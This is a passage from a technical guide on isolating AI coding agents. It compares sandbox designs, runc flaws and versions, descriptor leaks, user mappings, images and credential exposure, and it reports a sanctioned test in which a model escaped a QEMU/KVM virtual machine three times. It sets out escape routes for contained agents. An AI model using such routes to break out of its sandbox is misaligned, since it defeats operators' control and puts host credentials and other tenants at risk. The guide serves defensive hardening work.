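### How much of the host each design exposes

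Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov come closest in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). They ran the same Python job in five products on one server and recorded which system calls each product's host process made. They also counted the escape flaws that developers had disclosed in the two years to May 2026, including those that nobody had yet turned into a full escape.

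| Isolation (product) | Different host calls during the job | Calls the filter allows | Escape flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc (Daytona) | 62 | no filter | 4 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 0 |
| Firecracker (E2B) | 13 | 55 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | 8 | unknown; filter on 32 of 33 threads | 1 |
| libkrun (Microsandbox) | 25 | no filter | 0 |

Runc looks worse than it has to in Daytona, because Daytona starts containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter. That filter would still allow 361 system calls. The zero for libkrun means little, since the researchers found no published flaws of any kind in it and no sign that its developers use automated tests to look for them.

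The count for runc doesn't include flaws in the kernel that containers share with the host, for which the public catalogue gained about 3,500 entries in the same period. Code in a microVM mostly reaches its own kernel instead, and to escape from there it needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the host's support for virtual machines.

Well-designed isolation was not always well maintained. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, although newer versions fixed two serious flaws. The default Firecracker version for self-hosted E2B was 399 days old and lacked the fix for an escape flaw. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five, but its runc was up to date.

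### Escapes from virtual machines

A separate kernel does not make escape impossible. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes a test at the security company Trail of Bits. He asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine that used QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, and KVM, the Linux kernel's support for virtual machines. By his count, the model escaped three times. It first used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, although that attempt crashed the host before it finished. After an update, the model combined flaws whose fixes had not reached Dinaburg's Linux distribution. After he rebuilt QEMU from the latest source, it found and used several previously unknown flaws.

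The test was easier than a real escape in that the model connected to the virtual machine from outside, over the network, and could carry on after crashing it. QEMU also emulates much more hardware than Firecracker, which gives an attacker more devices to target. But Firecracker and Kata commonly rely on KVM too, and flaws in the host's kernel can affect them. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw let a guest read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Researchers used the flaw to run code on a host only in laboratory tests.

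Of the three choices, a microVM for each agent still seems best for a host that matters, provided the operator keeps it updated and uses virtual disks. A bug in runc alone is then not enough to reach the host. gVisor offers much of the same protection where virtual machines can't run. runc with a user namespace is better suited to agents whose host contains only their own work.

### Host programs that trust the agent's files

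An agent can affect the host without escaping its sandbox if a program on the host later runs what the agent wrote. An editor or build tool may do this as soon as a developer opens the project. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on attacks through host software that reads a coding agent's output.

Two past flaws in Claude Code show that an attack may need little action from the user. According to Rashidi, versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the warning about untrusted projects. Until version 2.0.65, a malicious project could also send out the user's Anthropic keys before the user had decided whether to trust it. No runtime or virtual machine prevents this, because the host program opens the files itself. It is safest to build, test or open an agent's work in another sandbox.

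### The runc version in use

An operator should first find out which runc the container engine runs. A host can have two copies, one from Docker's packages and one from the Linux distribution, and `docker info` shows which one Docker is using. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found runc 1.3.3 in Docker Engine 29.0.0 and 1.3.5 in 29.4.0.

| Flaw | First fixed releases of runc | Earlier releases affected |
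|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-9962 | 1.0.0-rc3 | all |
| CVE-2019-5736 | 1.0.0-rc7 | all |
| CVE-2024-21626 | 1.1.12 | from 1.0.0-rc93 |
| CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | all known |
| CVE-2025-52565 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | from 1.0.0-rc3 |
| CVE-2026-41579 (links in `/dev`) | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 | not exploitable through Docker |

A version number below these indicates a missing fix unless the distributor has added the fix to an older version. Ubuntu maintains one runc package that moves to new versions and another that stays on an old version and receives fixes. But it declined to fix the three 2025 flaws in the standard package for Ubuntu 24.04 because the backport was "too intrusive". After the June 2026 announcement, Debian still listed its packages based on 1.1.5 and 1.1.15 as vulnerable to the `/dev` flaw.

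runc's developers stopped repairing the 1.1 series when they released 1.3.0, even for critical flaws. They have since dropped 1.2 as well, and planned to end support for 1.3 in October 2026. Someone who installs runc directly should therefore use at least 1.4.3 or a stable 1.5 release, such as runc 1.5.1 from July 2026.

An updated runc protects the next `docker exec` without a restart, because each call starts a new runc process. It does not undo an earlier escape or fix kernel flaws. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes published exploit code that could let a container gain root on an Ubuntu 26.04 host, whichever version of runc the host uses.

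### Descriptors in a fresh process

The operator should next start a container exactly as the harness does and list the first process's open descriptors before the agent has run anything. The list should contain descriptors 0, 1 and 2, along with one that the listing itself opens. A link to a directory nobody meant to share may indicate a leak, as may a path that doesn't exist in the container. The operator should repeat the test in a process started with `docker exec`, since runc uses partly different code for it.

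Because of attacks like those of 2024, the operator also has to check that the working directory is inside the container. Neither test can show which file descriptors runc init had open just before it started the program.

### Extra descriptors from the harness

The harness may also leak its own open files. With `docker exec`, it sends a request to Docker's background service, so its open files don't pass into the container. A harness that starts runc or a virtual machine monitor itself can pass them on by accident. Boxlite, a library for running code in virtual machines, closes all inherited descriptors before starting a virtual machine. According to a comment in its source code, these might include credentials and sockets.

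The harness's log file, database connection or control socket should never appear in the sandbox. The operator should be equally wary of mounted sockets, because anyone who can send commands to Docker's control socket can usually take over the host. A test for leaked descriptors right after the harness starts may miss files that it opens later, so the operator should repeat the test while the harness is running several tasks. Even if the test finds no leaks, a socket that the harness passes on purpose may connect to a service that is unsafe to expose.

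### User mapping

The kernel shows a process's user ID mapping in `/proc/<pid>/uid_map`. Each line gives the first ID inside the namespace, the matching ID outside and the number of IDs in the range. The operator should read the file from the host and check that ID 0 inside does not match ID 0 outside.

A mapping to an unused range, such as 100000 onwards, is a good result for that container, but it does not show that other containers have different ranges or that the runtime itself runs without root.

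For gVisor and microVMs, the process on the host is the one to check, because the mapping the agent sees belongs to its own kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this process ran as the host's root by default in all five products, while gVisor's documentation describes its sandbox process as running in a separate user namespace. Both could be true if the namespace maps its root to the host's root, the mapping Brauner warned about.

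### A fixed working directory

The harness should start every command in the container's root directory and let the shell inside change to the project directory. By then runc has closed its files, so a planted link can lead the shell only to places the container could already reach. Passing `docker exec` a working directory that the agent chose or can replace is a bad sign.

A fixed directory doesn't stop attack 3b on the 2024 flaw, so this check is no substitute for updating runc.

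### Trusted images

A digest is a checksum of an image's contents, so it always identifies the same image, even if the image's name later points to different contents. Yan and colleagues used digests throughout their experiments to make sure that an agent's work and its later grading used the same image.

The worst setup is a harness that builds images from instructions the agent can edit, on the same Docker host that runs other work. These builds should run in a disposable virtual machine. A matching digest proves only that the image hasn't changed, so an image that was harmful from the start will still pass the check.

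### A new sandbox for each task

Files, processes or installed packages from one task should not appear in the next. Yan and colleagues found that resetting the project's source code was not enough when they reused sandboxes for grading. Their daemon also compares installed packages, home directories, running processes and other state with a record made at the start. It can detect changes only to what it recorded, so the service uses each sandbox at most eight times. Starting a new sandbox for each task is simpler and leaves less to check.

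Sandboxes can also outlive their tasks. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes kept running after the programs that had requested them gave up, until a general clean-up removed them. Operators should therefore compare the running sandboxes with the tasks that should be running.

A new sandbox does not guarantee a clean host. If the last agent escaped, its changes to the host remain. A shared cache or volume can also carry files from one sandbox to the next.

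### Credentials within reach

Finally, the operator should check what an escaped agent could find on the host. It should not be able to find cloud login keys, a model provider's key, deployment passwords or other customers' files. Many cloud machines can also request credentials from a metadata service over the network, and code in a container may be able to reach that service without escaping. Amazon's sandboxes carry no Kubernetes login token, and network rules block its coding agents from reaching the metadata service.

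Testing isolation rules from inside the sandbox is better than reading the configuration. In one of Amazon's checks, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outside access reached the internet, because the label takes effect only in a modified version of the software that created them.

A host without credentials is still useful to an attacker. An escaped agent could tamper with later tasks or attack other machines on the same network. It could also wait for an administrator to log in and steal their credentials.
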